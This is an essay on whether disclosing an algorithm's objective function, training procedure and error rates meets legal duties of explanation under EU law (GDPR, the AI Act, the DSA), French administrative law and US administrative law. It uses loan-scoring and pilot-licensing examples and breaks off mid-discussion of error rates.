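# Is knowing how an algorithm optimises enough to meet legal demands for explanation?

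## What is known when an algorithm's optimisation is known

Banks, tax authorities, hospitals and courts use algorithms to help decide things like who gets a loan, whose tax return gets audited and which prisoners go free. In many countries, the law requires whoever makes such a decision to explain it.

Many of these algorithms learn from past cases, which complicates the duty to explain their decisions. Coglianese and Lehr (2019) explain in *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* that in a traditional statistical analysis, a person decides which facts to use and how to combine them, and the calculation supplies only the weights. In machine learning, the program tries many combinations of facts and keeps whatever predicts best. Its builders may have formal knowledge of the system, meaning that they know exactly what quantity it optimises and by what steps. They may still lack an intuitive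 account, meaning a short explanation in ordinary language of why the system behaves as it does, which a person could use to predict or judge it. Lawyers and computer scientists disagree about whether formal knowledge alone satisfies the law.

People on both sides of that disagreement tend to conflate four kinds of knowledge: knowing the objective function, the training procedure, the trained model, and why a particular case came out as it did. Knowing any one of these is not enough to know the next.

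### Objective, training and validation

The objective function is the quantity that an algorithm's builders set it to maximise or minimise. In ordinary least squares regression, the textbook method for fitting a line to data, it is the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual values. Some machine-learning methods have the same objective. People choose the objective, and that choice is often a policy decision. Coglianese and Lehr give the example of traffic lights in Los Angeles, where a learning system sets the colours to minimise congestion. A driver who knows this objective knows what the city wanted from its lights, but not how the system decides to show red at a particular junction.

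The training procedure is the steps by which a learning algorithm adjusts a model to improve the objective function on the training data, which are past cases with known outcomes. A good result on these cases proves little, because a flexible model can fit chance patterns in them as well as lasting ones. Analysts therefore set aside some past cases as test data before training and measure the finished model on those. Validation here means any measurement of a model on cases that played no part in its training.

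European law makes finer distinctions between these terms. In the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (European Commission, *Article 3*), "validation data" means cases that developers use both to evaluate the system and to tune its learning process, while "testing data" means cases used for an independent check before the system goes on sale. The "provider" is the body that develops a system and puts it on the market or into service, and the "deployer" is the body that uses it. Amendments from the Council of the European Union (2026) do not change these definitions.

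Validation produces an error rate for a whole set of cases. A bank could learn from it that its model is wrong about one loan in ten without learning which facts the model relies on.

Even a full description of the procedure does not determine which model it produces. Leo Breiman, the statistician who developed the random forest method discussed below, considered choosing the best five predictors out of thirty for a regression (Breiman 2001). There are about 140,000 possible sets, and typically many of them come within one per cent of the lowest error while suggesting different conclusions about which facts matter. When he removed a random two or three per cent of the training data, he could get a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on the same simple data, changing only the random starting weights, and found 32 distinct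 solutions of about equal accuracy. Someone with the data, the code and a record of every random draw could rerun the training and recover the model exactly, but a description of the method alone would not be enough, however precise.

Some training procedures come with guarantees. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) separates transparency of the training algorithm from transparency of the whole model and of its parts. He notes that for linear models, which multiply each fact by a weight and add up the results, one can prove that training will reach a single solution, even on data nobody has seen yet. This proof describes how training will behave, but it doesn't establish what the weights will be.

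### A refused loan

Take a bank that trains a linear model on its past loans, with the objective of making the squared gap between predicted and actual repayment as small as possible. Training returns this rule, with money in thousands:

score = 40 + 0.5 × income − 1.5 × debts + 4 × years at address

The bank lends to anyone who scores 60 or more. An applicant has an income of 40, debts of 10 and two years at the current address. The score is 40 + 20 − 15 + 8 = 53, so the bank refuses the loan.

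This is an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to read in full and apply by hand. It is readable partly because it is linear, but also because it has only three terms. Lipton points out that a linear model with enough inputs, or a deep enough decision tree, can be harder to understand than a compact neural network. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, has cited interpretability as a reason for building its scores with logistic regression, a close relative of the formula above.

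Even so, the formula does not give a unique reason for the refusal. The applicant fell seven points short. An income of 54, debts of about 5.3, or 21 more months at the same address would have made up the difference. Debts are the natural thing to blame because they are the only item that took points away, but someone who compared the applicant with higher-paid borrowers would blame income. People can agree on the arithmetic, but which part of it counts as "the reason" depends on the comparison the person asking has in mind.

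An individual weight can also depend on which other variables the formula includes. Four points per year at an address is the weight in a formula that also contains income and debts. If the bank added the applicant's age, that weight might shrink or change sign. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

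### The same objective with 500 trees

Now suppose the bank keeps the objective and the past loans but trains a random forest. A random forest consists of many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions (is income above 35? are debts below 12?) that ends in a score. In Breiman's method the trees differ because, at every branching point, the procedure considers only a few of the available facts, drawn at random. For a numerical score, the forest's output is the average over all the trees.

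Suppose there are 500 trees, each six questions deep, and their scores for the same applicant range from 30 to 75 and average 53. The bank refuses again. The calculation is open and exact, so anyone with the trees can reproduce the score by answering at most 3,000 simple questions and taking an average. At ten seconds a question, this would take up to just over eight hours. That person would have confirmed the 53 but would still have no short statement of the rule that produced it.

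An analyst can learn little about the forest from one tree. Coglianese and Lehr write that a single tree's structure gives an analyst no information about how the forest as a whole predicts, which slightly overstates a sound point, since each tree supplies one five-hundredth of the score. The tree the analyst happens to open may score the applicant at 66, above the cut-off. Its questions reflect its own random draws. A higher income might raise the score in that tree and lower it in the next, so an analyst cannot learn even the direction of an effect from one tree.

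The number of sentences needed to describe a model grows quickly with the number and depth of its trees. In *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles*, Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko (2025) predicted household income using data on about 4,000 respondents to the 2022 US General Social Survey. They could state a single tree in four sentences, but 500 trees of depth six took 32,000, one for each of the 64 endpoints of each tree. They used boosting, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, but the count works the same way for a forest of that size. *Managing explanations*, a paper for financial regulators by Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), cites an estimate that people can understand only up to about seven rules at once.

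People accept this because the larger model predicts better. Among respondents held out of training, the single tree accounted for 28 per cent of the variation in income and the ensemble for 55 per cent. Breiman graded single trees A+ for interpretability and B for prediction, and forests F for interpretability and A+ for prediction. The gain varies between data sets, though. In his tests, a forest cut the error in recognising printed letters from 12.4 to 3.4 per cent, but on a diabetes data set only from 25.3 to 24.2 per cent.

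Some kinds of short description are still possible. Liu and colleagues' method extracts ten rules from their ensemble, and these account for 50 per cent of the variation, most of what the full set achieved. A bank could make its decisions with such rules instead. If it keeps using the forest, the ten rules describe a second model, which will disagree with the forest about some applicants.

Explaining a single decision can take an impractical amount of computation even when the model is completely known. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) studied questions such as whether fixing a given set of facts about a case guarantees the outcome whatever the other facts are, and how few facts would have to change to alter the outcome. A computer can answer both questions quickly for a single decision tree. For a large ensemble of trees, both are intractable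 under the standard but unproved assumption that P ≠ NP. Shrinking the individual trees does not help, but reducing their number does.

These are worst-case results, so a quick answer for a particular forest remains possible, and with only three facts per applicant the bank's computer could find one by searching. Searching becomes a problem when files hold hundreds of facts. Bassan and colleagues also distinguish ease of computation from human understanding, and an answer computed quickly could still be too long for anyone to follow.

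A model like the forest is inscrutable, meaning that its rule is too complex for a person to grasp even after full disclosure. A short rule can also be puzzling, for example if a letter in a taxpayer's surname helps to predict fraud. This separate problem is called nonintuitiveness. Inscrutability is older than machine learning. The expert systems of the 1970s used rules that people had written by hand, and they also became too complex for their users to follow.

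### Explaining the learning and explaining the result

*Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes between explaining the learning algorithm and explaining the trained algorithm. An explanation of the learning algorithm covers the aim of training, the data used and how the model came to weigh the facts as it does. An explanation of the trained algorithm covers what happens once the model is in use, such as the main factors that led it to flag a payment as suspicious. According to the paper, a user or regulator may not need to know how the algorithm learns from its errors, but the function it is designed to maximise or minimise is "of key importance".

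The bank's linear formula supports their claim. A regulator who discovers that the bank trained on profit per customer, when it had spoken only of repayment, has learned something important. It doesn't matter whether the computer found the weights in one step or in thousands, because both methods produce the same formula. The claim is weaker for other models. Breiman's 32 networks had the same objective and came out different only because training began from different points, so details of the optimisation can determine which rule is applied to people. The bank's objective was also the same for the formula and the forest, so a regulator who knew only the objective could not tell which of the two the bank was using.

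In *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, Goodman and Flaxman (2016) argue that an algorithm can be explained only if a human can articulate and understand the trained model. At a minimum, they would want to know which features play the largest role and whether the model is more or less likely to recommend a loan if the applicant belongs to a minority. They also cite three barriers to transparency identified by Jenna Burrell: organisations conceal their methods, most people cannot read code, and optimisation over very many variables does not match the way people reason. Disclosure and education can help with the first two, but the third remains even when an expert has full access to the model.

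### Who asks for an explanation

Much of the disagreement between these two papers arises because they are about explanations for different people. At least five parties ask for explanations, for different purposes.

Regulators want to check that a firm follows the rules and to hold it responsible if it does not. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe the worry in finance that a model nobody understands could underprice risk for years before anyone noticed. Regulators are mostly interested in a model's overall behaviour and much less in the reasons for one refusal.

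Coglianese and Lehr write that officials in American administrative law owe what they call reasoned transparency, an explanation of why the government acted that lets others evaluate the soundness of its reasoning. A judge deciding a dispute may also need to find out whether a system discriminates. Beaudouin and colleagues expect litigation over a serious accident to involve examining the source code and the training and test data. Sending that material to a loan applicant would be pointless.

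The deployer (in the example, the bank's lending staff) has to decide whether to rely on the output and when to overrule it. Deployers often know less than outsiders assume. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a survey by British financial authorities in which half the respondents said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, because other companies had supplied the models.

The affected person usually asks about a single decision. They may want to do better next time, and for that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest a counterfactual explanation, a statement of what would have had to be different for the decision to change. Their example is a mortgage that the lender would have approved had the customer's average debt been 15 per cent lower. The person may also want to contest the result. If the refused applicant owed 5 but the bank had recorded 10, the correct score was 60.5 and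 the bank should have approved the loan. The applicant can discover this only by learning that debts counted and what figure the bank used.

The public, including journalists and campaign groups, wants to see what institutions are doing and to argue about it. Coglianese and Lehr call access for this purpose "fishbowl transparency". Voters may care more about whether a benefits agency trains its system to find fraud or people in need than about any weight in the model, so knowing the objective function could give them most of the information they want.

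Someone may know an algorithm's objective function and training procedure completely, and may also have the trained model, even though nobody can give a short account in ordinary language of why the system behaves as it does. The question is whether disclosing that knowledge meets the law's demand for an explanation, given who is asking and what they need it for.

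## What the law asks to be explained, and to whom

No European law contains a general duty to explain algorithms, but several laws contain narrower duties. The main ones are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since May 2018; the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms; the Artificial Intelligence Act; and a French code that governs how public bodies deal with citizens. Someone with only formal knowledge of a system could comply with some of these duties but not others.

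### Data protection law

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions made solely by a machine that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the decision. The article does not use the word "explanation".

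Articles 13 and 14 require an organisation that obtains someone's data, from them or from another source, to tell them certain things without waiting for a request. Article 15 lets the person ask for much the same information at any time. If the organisation makes the kind of decisions Article 22 covers, the information must include "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the expected consequences. Article 12 requires this information to be concise and intelligible. Goodman and Flaxman treat Article 12 as an attempt to make up for most people's inability to read code, but they see no similar remedy for models that are beyond human reasoning.

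The bank in the earlier example could meet these requirements for its linear model by sending the applicant the formula and the cut-off, with a line explaining each term. For the forest, it could truthfully write that it had trained 500 trees to minimise the squared error in predicted repayment. This is a short and exact statement of how the system learned, but the applicant would not learn from it that debts counted. Sending all the trees would provide that information, but it would not be concise. Formal knowledge might pass as "the logic involved", but it is much harder to call it meaningful and intelligible unless the model is simple.

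### The dispute over a right to explanation

Lawyers were arguing about these articles before they took effect. In 2016 Goodman and Flaxman wrote that the GDPR would "effectively create" a right to explanation, which would let people ask for an explanation of an algorithmic decision about them. They relied on the phrase "the logic involved". Companies had reason to care whether this was correct, since the maximum fine was 20 million euros or 4 per cent of global revenue, whichever was greater.

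Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in a 2017 paper, *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. They distinguished explaining how a system works in general from explaining why it reached a particular decision. The GDPR mentions an explanation of "the decision reached" only in recital 71, part of the preamble. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but recitals do not create duties. The European Parliament had wanted the phrase in the binding text, but it ended up in the preamble after negotiations, so leaving it out of the binding text looked deliberate. Wachter and her co-authors also pointed out that an organisation usually has to give the information in Articles 13 and 14 before it has decided anything, so that information can only be about the system. They concluded that Article 15, which uses the same words, has the same meaning.

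Their argument from timing works well for Articles 13 and 14 but is weaker for Article 15, because a person can make a request under it after the bank has turned them down. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles took the other side in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017). They argued that the information must be meaningful to the person who receives it, and must at least help that person use their other rights, such as the right to contest a decision. They also doubted that one can explain a system without explaining its decisions, since anyone who understands the whole system and knows the inputs can work out the output.

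That last argument depends on what "understands" means. Given a complete description of an inscrutable model such as the forest, people can work out every decision it makes and still be unable to explain any of them.

Even the narrow reading requires more than the objective function. Wachter and her co-authors gave decision trees, criteria and classification structures as examples of what a general explanation might cover, and all of these are facts about the trained model. The EU's data protection authorities, then acting together as the Article 29 Working Party, took a broader view in guidelines revised in February 2018. They said an organisation need not disclose its full algorithm or explain it in complex terms, but must tell people enough for them to understand the reasons for the decision. On this view, disclosing formal knowledge of the algorithm could be insufficient for compliance,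 and very little of it might be needed.

According to AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, opinion had shifted towards a right to explanation by the time the EU was about to adopt the AI Act. It cites Advocate General Priit Pikamäe, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, who read Article 15 of the GDPR as covering both the method of calculation and "the reasons for a certain result". The Court ruled on Article 15 in 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

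Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of digital reforms that covers data processing and cybersecurity as well as AI, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. One proposal would reword the opening of Article 22 to list the conditions under which an organisation may leave a decision to a machine, instead of granting a right. The part of the package on AI became law in July 2026 and does not amend the GDPR. The change to Article 22 was still a proposal at that point.

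### The documents that providers must write

The AI Act comes closest to explicitly requiring formal knowledge. Article 11 requires the provider of a high-risk system to write technical documentation before putting the system on the market. High-risk systems include some safety components of products and systems used for the purposes in Annex III, such as credit scoring, hiring, education and policing. The documentation is for national authorities and "notified bodies", organisations that certify products.

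The contents required by *Annex IV*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, include the system's "general logic", what it "is designed to optimise for" and "the relevance of the different parameters". The provider must also describe the training methods and data, the validation and testing procedures, and the system's accuracy for particular groups of people. Someone with formal knowledge could write most of this.

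Someone who knows only how the algorithm optimises could not write all the documentation that Annex IV of the EU AI Act requires. The provider must give the rationale for its main design choices, its assumptions about the people concerned, and any foreseeable harmful side effects. Nobody can tell from an objective function's formula why the provider chose it. The provider must also assess which technical measures deployers will need to interpret the outputs. Annex IV does not list the trained model's weights or the source code. An authority that wants the code must make a separate, reasoned request under Article 74, and can do so only after other ways of checking the system have proved insufficient.

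Similar rules cover general-purpose models, such as those that power chatbots. Their providers must keep documentation ready for national authorities and for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Annex XI, which artificialintelligenceact.eu also reproduces, repeats the wording almost exactly. The provider must state "what the model is designed to optimise for" and the relevance of its parameters, "as applicable". Elsewhere in the annex, "parameters" means the numbers that a model learns in training. A large model has many billions of them, and nobody can state the relevance of each one, so a provider will have to read the word more loosely or rely on "as applicable".

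Companies that build products on these models receive less information than authorities do. Their list, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Annex XII*, covers the model's tasks, architecture, inputs and outputs, and training data, but not what the model optimises. Under the code of practice published by the European Commission (2025), authorities need their information to carry out their tasks under the Act, while companies need theirs to integrate the model and meet their own obligations. The Act therefore treats the model's objective as information for authorities.

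### What deployers and affected persons receive

Article 13 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that their operation is transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must also cover, "where applicable", any features of the system that help to explain its output.

How much this requires depends on what it means to interpret an output. Suppose the provider of the bank's forest told the loan officer that 70 per cent of past applicants who scored about 53 repaid their loans. The officer would then know what the score means and could use it sensibly without knowing how this applicant got it. A provider could argue that this is enough, and could get the figure from validation data alone. But an officer who has to notice when the score is wrong about someone needs to know what it is based on. The wording allows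 both readings and does not require an interpretable model.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives an affected person the right to an explanation from the deployer. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the right covers decisions that a deployer bases on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken".

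The second phrase refers to the decision, not the model. A bank might therefore satisfy it by saying that its officer looked at the score and the payslips, gave most weight to the score and refused because it was below 60. In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), BEUC, which represents European consumer groups, reads the phrase more strictly. It wants the explanation to include the specific data used and how they led to the outcome, in enough detail for the person to spot a breach of the law and complain about it. BEUC is asking the EU to publish guidelines to this effect, which suggests that the text alone does not guarantee such an explanation. On either reading, a deployer who disclosed only the objective function would not comply, because the objective function is not an element of any particular decision.

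Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. BEUC infers that it does not apply whenever a person can get an explanation under the GDPR. It would then mostly cover decisions where a human makes the final choice based on a system's output, since Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based solely on automated processing.

### Whether Article 86 is in force

Most of the AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect six days earlier and postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Those sections contain Articles 11 and 13 and the rule for classifying systems as high-risk. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to safety components and products under Annex I.

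The amendment gave no new date for Chapter IX, which contains Article 86. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, confirms that provisions without a new date keep the old one. Formally, then, the right to an explanation under Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act probably has little effect yet, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rule that makes a system high-risk does not apply until December 2027. A claimant could reply that Article 86 identifies the systems it covers by reference to Annex III, which anyone can already consult. Article 111 is a stronger objection to such a claim. If a system was on the market before the high-risk rules start to apply, the Act binds its operators only if its design changes significantly after that date. Every system now in use falls into this group. Taken literally,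 this means that a bank that installed its scoring model in 2025 and never significantly changes its design may never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86, although it may owe one under the GDPR. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

The gap between the dates also makes it harder for a deployer to explain a decision today, because the deployer would often need help that Article 13 does not yet oblige the provider to give.

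### Recommender systems and French public bodies

Article 27 of the Digital Services Act has applied since February 2024. It covers recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos or products that an online platform shows to each user. The platform must set out the system's "main parameters" in its terms and conditions, in plain language, along with any options for users to change them. It must give at least the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. The smallest companies are exempt.

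The objective function is more useful here than in a loan decision. Learning that a platform ranks videos by how long people are likely to watch them tells a user much of why their feed looks as it does. Disclosing this would still not satisfy Article 27, because the platform must also say which facts about the user or the video matter most. The article requires this information in the terms and conditions, which are the same for every user, and does not entitle anyone to an explanation of a single recommendation.

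French law goes furthest in giving individuals formal knowledge. Under a 2016 statute and a 2017 decree, now part of the code on relations between the public and the administration, a public body that uses an algorithm to reach a decision about someone must tell them so. If the person asks, the body must also disclose, in an intelligible form, how far the algorithm contributed to the decision, which data it used and where they came from, what operations it performed, and which parameters and, where appropriate, weightings it applied to their situation. The body may withhold legally protected secrets.

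If the bank were a French public body and used the linear formula, it could comply with the French rules in half a page by listing each weight beside the applicant's figure. The forest has no short list of weights to disclose. The rules suit programs that officials write by hand, such as a formula for calculating a tax or benefit.

In June 2018, France's Constitutional Council held that an authority leaving a decision entirely to an algorithm must control the algorithm well enough to explain to the person affected, in detail and in an intelligible form, how it was applied to them. An authority therefore may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval. A random forest that officials train once, test and then freeze does not revise its own rules, so it would escape this prohibition, but it could still fail the requirement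 for a detailed and intelligible explanation.

### Whether regulators get the formulas and people get the reasons

These duties suggest a simple pattern, in which formal knowledge goes to regulators and an intelligible account goes to the people affected.

| Duty | Who informs whom | Required content | Would formal knowledge be enough? | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13 to 15 | Organisation informs the person whose data it uses | Meaningful information about the logic of solely automated decisions | Only if the model is simple | May 2018 |
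| AI Act, Article 11 and Annex IV | Provider informs authorities and notified bodies | Objective, logic, training, testing, design rationale | For most items | 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems |
| AI Act, Article 53 and Annex XI | Provider of a general-purpose model informs the AI Office and national authorities | Objective, training, data, design rationale | For most items | 2 August 2025 |
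| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider informs deployer | What the deployer needs to interpret and use the output | Unclear | 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer informs affected person | Role of the system and main elements of the decision | No | 2 August 2026, probably with little effect before December 2027 |
| Digital Services Act, Article 27 | Platform informs users | Main criteria and reasons for their importance | In part | February 2024 |
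| French administrative code | Public body informs affected person, on request | Data, operations, parameters and weightings in that person's case | Only if the rule is readable | 2017 |

The pattern holds for the AI Act's documentation rules and for Article 86. It has exceptions in both directions.

Some laws, such as the French code and a 2019 Idaho statute, give formal knowledge to the people affected. O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability*, describes the Idaho law as a broad requirement of model and data transparency. It covers the tools that courts use to assess the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Anyone may inspect the records that the builder used to create and validate such a tool, and a defendant may review all the calculations and data behind their own score. The builder cannot refuse a defendant by claiming a trade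 secret. The law relies on defence lawyers and outside experts to interpret the material.

Regulators often have a right to more than formulas. The 2026 amendment lets the AI Office order companies under its supervision to provide "access to, and explanations relating to, their AI systems". Its inspectors may also question staff and record the answers. Authorities that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain the AI Act documentation they need "in accessible language". The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of their algorithms to regulators who ask.

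The pattern therefore describes what affected persons are usually denied more accurately than what regulators receive. Regulators can generally demand both formal knowledge and an explanation of it, whereas affected persons can generally demand only an account they can follow. Affected persons also get the underlying figures in the few places where a legislature has decided that they, or someone acting for them, should be able to check the calculation.

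## The view that disclosing the objective and the error rate is enough

The most permissive answer comes from American administrative law. Coglianese and Lehr argue that a government agency may rely on a system whose decisions nobody can explain in ordinary language, as long as the agency discloses what the system optimises, shows how often it is right and lets people check the data about themselves. Their argument covers only public bodies in the United States, since the duties it rests on do not bind a private bank. They welcome methods that explain more, but do not think the law requires them.

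### Fishbowl and reasoned transparency

The argument depends on the distinction between fishbowl transparency, which means seeing what the government does, and reasoned transparency, which means being told why. The word "fishbowl" comes from a 1983 memo at the Environmental Protection Agency. American law secures fishbowl transparency through open meetings, published proposals for regulations and the Freedom of Information Act. An agency could publish every email about a decision without justifying it. The two kinds of transparency still overlap, because an agency cannot justify a decision without disclosing the facts and analysis behind it.

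Coglianese and Lehr think machine learning raises no new issues of fishbowl transparency. If a contractor keeps its software secret, the agency can negotiate a different contract or build its own system. They therefore set secrecy aside and suppose that anyone can see the objective function, the list of inputs, the training and test data and the source code. Everyone would then have formal knowledge of the system, but it would still be inscrutable. They conclude that this inscrutability alone would almost certainly not stop an agency from giving legally adequate reasons.

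### A pilot's licence decided by forecast

Their main example is an imagined system for licensing commercial pilots. At present the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has fixed requirements for age, flying hours and performance in written and flight tests. In the imagined system, applicants would consent to the FAA running an algorithm on their school and medical records, social media posts and detailed recordings of their training flights. The algorithm would forecast how risky each applicant was, and the FAA would grant a licence if the risk fell below a threshold. People would still choose what to forecast and where to set the threshold, but the FAA could not explain in the ordinary way why a particular applicant had failed.

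They deliberately chose a system whose output determines the decision. If the law allows that, it should also allow a system that only advises an official who has independent reasons for the decision.

Rational basis review is the weakest of the three legal tests they apply. Under the constitutional guarantee of due process, courts check that a government action is a rational way to pursue a legitimate purpose. The government does not have to give its reason, as long as a court can think of one. To pass this test, the FAA would need to disclose only the outcome variable (what the system forecasts) and the objective function. These would show what the agency wanted and that the system was optimising for it.

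Procedural due process requires more. It applies when the government decides an individual's case and the decision affects their life, liberty or property. It includes a right to some statement of reasons, though the Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that this need not be a full opinion. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court told judges to weigh the person's interests, the risk of a wrong decision and the cost of extra procedure. Coglianese and Lehr conclude that the FAA would also have to disclose the applicant's own data, so that the applicant could correct it; the system's error rates on test data; and evidence that the program ran correctly, perhaps a cryptographic proof. Coglianese and Lehr expect the balance to favour accurate systems, which reduce both mistakes and costs.

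Supporters of this view cite *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court let a judge consult a risk score at sentencing even though its developer kept the weights secret. The court was satisfied that the defendant could check his own answers and criminal record. The case offers limited support for a system that decides alone, because the score was only one factor in the sentence.

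The third test comes from the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires courts to set aside "arbitrary and capricious" decisions by federal agencies. In *State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court read this as a duty to examine the relevant data and give a satisfactory explanation. The FAA would have to justify the policy choices built into its objective, such as how many safe applicants it is willing to turn away to keep out one dangerous one. It would have to pick a figure, defend it under the statute and answer public comments about it, and it would also have to validate the system. A court would then look for a clear error of judgment in the design and testing, and would not require an intuitive explanation of each result.

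### What courts have asked about models

The best evidence for this reading is *Alaska v. Lubchenco* (2011), in which the state challenged a federal decision to list the beluga whales of Cook Inlet as endangered. The agency had run more than 10,000 trials of a statistical model and chosen the version that best fitted the population counts from 1994 to 2008. That version estimated a 26 per cent risk of extinction within 100 years. Alaska complained that the agency had not explained why it relied on one model out of 31. The court sided with the agency, partly because nobody had proposed a better method. Coglianese and Lehr stress that the court relied on peer review and predictive performance, which an agency could also offer for an inscrutable model.

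The case supports their view less than they suggest. The court also noted that Alaska's own reviewer had found the model's assumptions reasonable, given what scientists knew about belugas. A biologist can judge an assumption about how whales live, but a random forest trained on applicants' files contains no such assumptions about pilots.

Other courts have asked for more. Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, cite decisions requiring agencies to explain the assumptions and methods behind a mathematical model and to provide "a full analytical defense" of any aspect that someone challenges. If an applicant challenged the system's use of social media posts and nobody at the FAA could say how the posts affected the forecast, the agency could defend how it tested the system but not its use of the posts.

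Lawyers disagree about how often judges would insist on this. Lauren McFerran of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute warned at a 2026 panel that black-box systems could make it hard for a court to tell whether an agency had reasoned properly (Government Executive, *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, 2026). Jones and Ünel, in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, expect courts not to examine the AI if the published rule is well supported and answers the main objections. But they are discussing AI that helps officials write rules. Those officials can give reasons of their own, whereas the imagined FAA's only reason for a refusal is the forecast.

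### The thermometer

Coglianese and Lehr think it should be enough for an agency to disclose an algorithm's objective, the data in the individual case and the results of validation tests. They compare the agency to an inspector who fines a restaurant for storing food too warm and has to show that the thermometer is accurate and was used properly.

The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the restaurant has a written rule that sets the maximum temperature, and the thermometer only supplies a fact to check against it, whereas in the licensing example the algorithm is the rule, as they point out. Second, the restaurant owner knows to make the fridge colder, but a refused applicant who reads the objective function doesn't know what to do differently.

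The other weakness is that some of the forecasts can't be tested. Anyone can check a thermometer by putting a second one in the same food, but nobody can check the forecast for a refused applicant, because that person never flies commercially. The FAA has performance records only for the pilots it licensed, so the error rate could be misleading for applicants unlike them.

In a more recent essay, *AI, Taxi Drivers, and Administrative Law*, Coglianese limits what validation can justify by distinguishing tools built for specific, repeatable tasks from chatbots that will answer anything. When he asked ChatGPT about the national ozone standard, it recommended lowering the limit from 70 to 60 parts per billion. The EPA could not lawfully adopt that figure just because the chatbot recommended it. The agency sets basically one national standard per pollutant, so there is no series of similar decisions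 from which to calculate an error rate. Officials would still have to study the health evidence and the alternatives.

For repeatable tasks, his position is stronger than before. He writes that if tests show a tool to be better than people, an agency that deliberately refuses to use it would almost certainly be acting arbitrarily. This follows from the comparison in *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, where Coglianese and Lai (2022) treat human decision-making as an algorithm too and ask which kind works better. Pilot licensing is repeatable, so his argument applies to it, but the FAA would still have the problem that nobody ever observes some applicants' flying.

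### Whether the objective states the legal purpose

The purpose of a pilot's licence is to keep dangerous people from flying, but no database records who is dangerous. Fatal accidents are probably too rare to train on, so the builders might use reported incidents instead. A conscientious pilot who reports every minor fault would then look riskier than one who hides them. The FAA could truthfully disclose that its system minimises the error in predicting reported incidents and has a very low error rate, even if the system favoured the wrong people. The error rate would not reveal this because the FAA would be measuring it against the same reports.

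Arkansas used an algorithm to assess how much care disabled people needed. According to The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* (2026), the algorithm reduced an amputee's home care because the patient had no "foot problems". The entry was correct but a poor measure of the patient's needs.

This is partly an argument for disclosure. If the FAA published its outcome variable, pilots would quickly point out that it penalised honest reporting, and under arbitrary-and-capricious review the agency would have to answer them. Rational basis review would protect pilots much less, because a court can easily imagine a link between reported incidents and safety. Either way, the disclosure has to be specific, because pilots would find nothing to object to in a statement like "The system maximises safety".

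Disclosing the objective also doesn't reveal which factors the model relies on, and under *State Farm* agencies may not rely on factors that Congress did not intend them to consider. The Regulatory Review gives the example of a recruitment tool that Amazon trained mostly on men's résumés. The goal was to find the best applicants, but the model marked down any résumé containing the word "women's". If Amazon had measured the model's accuracy against its own past hiring decisions, the biased scores might have counted as accurate.

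The article concludes that an agency cannot know exactly what an AI system considered. If that means an agency can find out nothing, it goes too far. Amazon's staff discovered the penalty, and an agency that holds the model can change one entry and see whether the result changes. But Amazon abandoned the project because its staff could not guarantee that they had removed every bias. Coglianese and Lehr accept that courts hearing discrimination claims will require transparency about algorithms. They leave nonintuitive rules aside because they think an agency need not show that a factor is intuitively relevant.

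### Whether an error rate gives a reason in one case

Suppose the FAA tests its system on the records of 1,000 pilots, 60 of whom proved dangerous. The system would have refused 35 of the dangerous pilots and 25 safe ones, and licensed the other 25 dangerous pilots. It is wrong about 50 of the 1,000 pilots, or 5 per cent. But 25 of its 60 refusals, or 42 per cent, are mistakes.

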